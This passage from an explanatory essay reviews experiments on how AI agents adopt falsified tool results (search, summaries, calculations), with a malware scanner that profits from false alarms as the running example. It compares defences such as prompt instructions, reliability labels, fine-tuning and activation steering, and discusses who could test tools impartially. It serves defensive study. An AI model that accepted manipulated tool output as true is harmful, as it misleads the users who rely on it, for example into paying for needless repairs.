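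In search, almost all the accuracy lost with "compare" came from one model. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen3-30B also received falsified answers to only 204 of the 418 questions, down from about 378 without the instruction, so it had probably stopped searching for many of them. For a model that keeps searching, "compare" may be the better choice. In the summaries, the loss was more widespread.

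The search figures also overstate how well the instructions worked. The adoption rate counts only questions on which the model received the false answer, and the instructions changed which questions those were. With "compare", for example, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. But that second rate included 85 questions on which the model hadn't received a false answer before, and it adopted the false answer on only 13 of them. On the 316 questions counted both with and without the instruction, its adoption fell by 3.1 points. Across the six models, "compare" reduced adoption in search by an average of 5.3 points on the questions counted both times, and "verify" reduced it by 4.0.

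However, the "verify" instruction had little chance to work in the search test. It asked for a follow-up search aimed at a different source, but Yang and colleagues falsified the results of that search too. The instruction would probably have helped more if the agent could have reached an accurate source. In the arithmetic test, models could work out the answer another way, and GPT-5.4-nano's adoption fell from 60.4% to 31.3% with the instruction. Gemma-4-31B's didn't fall (20.4% without the instruction and 20.7% with it), so anyone who adds such an instruction should test it on their own model.

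The "Verify" instruction has a more basic weakness for the shop owner, because it calls for a check only when something conflicts. For summaries of papers published after the models were trained, adoption was 58.2% without the instruction and 58.3% with it. The models knew nothing about those papers, just as an agent knows nothing about the owner's machine.

For sellers' tools, an instruction could instead depend on what is at stake. For example, the agent might have to get a second result from an unconnected operator before recommending any paid repair, if the second scan costs less than $110. Yang and colleagues didn't test anything like this. The nearest evidence comes from the reminder to consider a speaker's incentives, which only slightly improved how models judged real adverts.

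"Disclose" made little difference to adoption, and in summaries and calculations the change could have been due to chance. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted more of the false claims in summaries with the instruction (61.5%, up from 49.9%). But the instruction is mainly meant to let users see a conflict of interest. The results cover adoption and accuracy, not how often users received a warning. If the instruction led to more warnings, it could still help an owner who reads them before paying.

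### Labels on search results

The company that runs a search tool could also mark how reliable each result is. To test this, Yang and colleagues attached a label to every falsified search result and told the same six models to consider the label.

| Label on the falsified results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
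| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

The word "low" worked best, reducing adoption in all six models. Numbers had less effect, and the difference between the effects of 0.10 and 0.95 could have been chance. Labels naming an international news agency had nearly the same effect as labels naming a social network. When the researchers left out the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a significant effect. A directory that added reliability labels would therefore also need to get developers to mention the labels in their agents' instructions.

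Five points is a small effect for an explicit warning not to rely on the result. One reason may be that every result in a search carried the same label, so the model had no unlabeled result to choose instead. Labels may have more effect when an agent has a choice, since the "Sponsored" label in *Advertising to Agents* made most models much less likely to pick the promoted tool. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a label would help the shop owner more while her agent is choosing a scanner than after the scanner has raised an alarm.

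A one-word label is also too crude for a tool whose errors mostly go one way, because an agent might doubt its clean results as well as its alarms. A better label for the scanner that changes 60% of its clean results to alarms would be "raises alarms on 62% of clean machines and misses 2% of infected ones." An agent that knew how common infections are could then work out how much to trust each kind of result.

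### Training and steering

Instructions and labels leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues also trained three open-weight models to resist false search results, using four common methods. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples of good behaviour. One version used only runs with correct search results, and another added runs in which a model had resisted a false one. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses to the same false result, so that it prefers the response that resists. In group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers and gets a reward for correct ones.

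| Training method | Change in adoption, Qwen3-30B | Change in adoption, GPT-OSS-20B | Change in adoption, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct results | −1.2 points | +12.1 points | −6.1 points |
| Fine-tuning with examples of resistance | −4.5 points | +9.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Preference optimisation | −4.8 points | −1.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 points | +2.4 points | +0.8 points |

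Only preference optimisation reduced adoption in all three models, and in two of them the reduction could have been due to chance. Both kinds of fine-tuning also made every model less accurate when the search results were correct, by as much as 11 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A fifth method, which trained the smaller Gemma-4-12B to match another model's predictions, lowered accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly increased adoption.

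The small training sets limit what these failures prove. The fine-tuning examples included only 64 cases of resistance, and preference optimisation used 327 pairs. Qwen had also generated the examples, which may be why imitating them harmed the other two models more. A developer with far more data might do better. But training a model to resist sellers would also require cases in which the operator profits from an alarm and the trainer knows whether the alarm is true. The search questions included no such cases.

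The last method, *activation steering*, changes a model's internal activity while it works. Yang and colleagues measured how this activity differed after false and correct calculations. They then added that difference to the model's activity as it answered 100 new problems, hoping it would treat the result as suspect.

A mild dose helped Qwen3-30B, cutting adoption from 58% to 45% and raising accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%. At the strongest dose, adoption fell to 3%, but the model got only 10% of problems right even when the executor's results were correct. In Gemma-4-31B, the mild dose barely changed adoption and cut accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%, while a dose in the opposite direction raised that accuracy to 36%. The method therefore doesn't simply make a model more sceptical, and a low adoption rate can mean that the model has stopped giving useful answers. The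 method also requires access to the model's internals, so the shop owner and companies that build agents on other developers' closed models couldn't use it.

### Who could label tools

A label is useful only if someone tests the tool, and the tester shouldn't earn more from one result than from another. An operator that rates its own scanner fails this condition, and so do some of the outsiders who might test it instead.

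Companies that run tool directories are the most obvious candidates. Anthropic says that listing is free and "never will be" pay-to-play, so it has no fee to lose by giving a tool a bad label. But according to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*, its current labels show only how much review a connector has had. Anthropic also has an interest in a large directory full of popular tools. Claude can suggest any listed connector in a chat, so Anthropic would have to warn users about tools that its own assistant recommends.

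Independent directories already grade tools, but mostly on how well the operator has written the description. Glama, for example, assesses whether a description is concise and whether it covers enough for an agent to succeed on the first attempt. A scanner that reports nonexistent infections could score highly on both. On its *Google_search_console* page, Glama also promotes its own gateway, which sits between agents and tools and logs every call's inputs and outputs. Such logs could reveal a scanner that raises alarms on 64% of machines. But if Glama used them to rate tools, it would be rating the tools whose traffic its gateway carries, and a rating that drove users away could lose Glama business.

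Security companies have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection against risky tools and gain when tools look risky. PromptArmor assesses the risk of connectors, and on its page about Consensus it invites readers to book a demo of its monitoring service. There is no sign that it exaggerates, but an agent that relied on its ratings would have to discount them, as it would an alarm from a scanner whose operator sells repairs.

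Libraries come closer to having no stake, at least for research tools. *Who Decides What the AI Sees?* (Tay, 2026), a write-up of a conference talk to library staff, links to an essay by Lisa Hinchliffe about who will keep the catalogue of connectors. Librarians have long chosen databases for readers and earn no commission when a reader upgrades. They could judge whether Consensus leaves out relevant papers, but few could judge a malware scanner.

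For scanners, the German Automobile Association's test of 134 garages is a better model. A motoring club can pay for such tests out of its members' fees, which don't depend on how many garages fail. A consumer organisation could test scanners in the same way. Or every operator in a directory could pay the same fee into a testing fund, and the directory could assign testers at random, because lenient testers would get the most work if operators chose and paid their own.

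Testing needn't be expensive. Suppose a tester runs each scanner on 20 different clean machines and gives its alarms a low rating if four or more are false. An unrigged scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would get the low rating only 1.6% of the time. If the operator turned a quarter of the scanner's clean results into alarms, it would get the low rating 87% of the time. That is about the point at which the $300 repair stops being worth buying. The tester should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the operator can't recognise the test, and should repeat it every few months. Notion's error message, for example, took at least three forms between July and November, and a test in July would have missed the trial offer.
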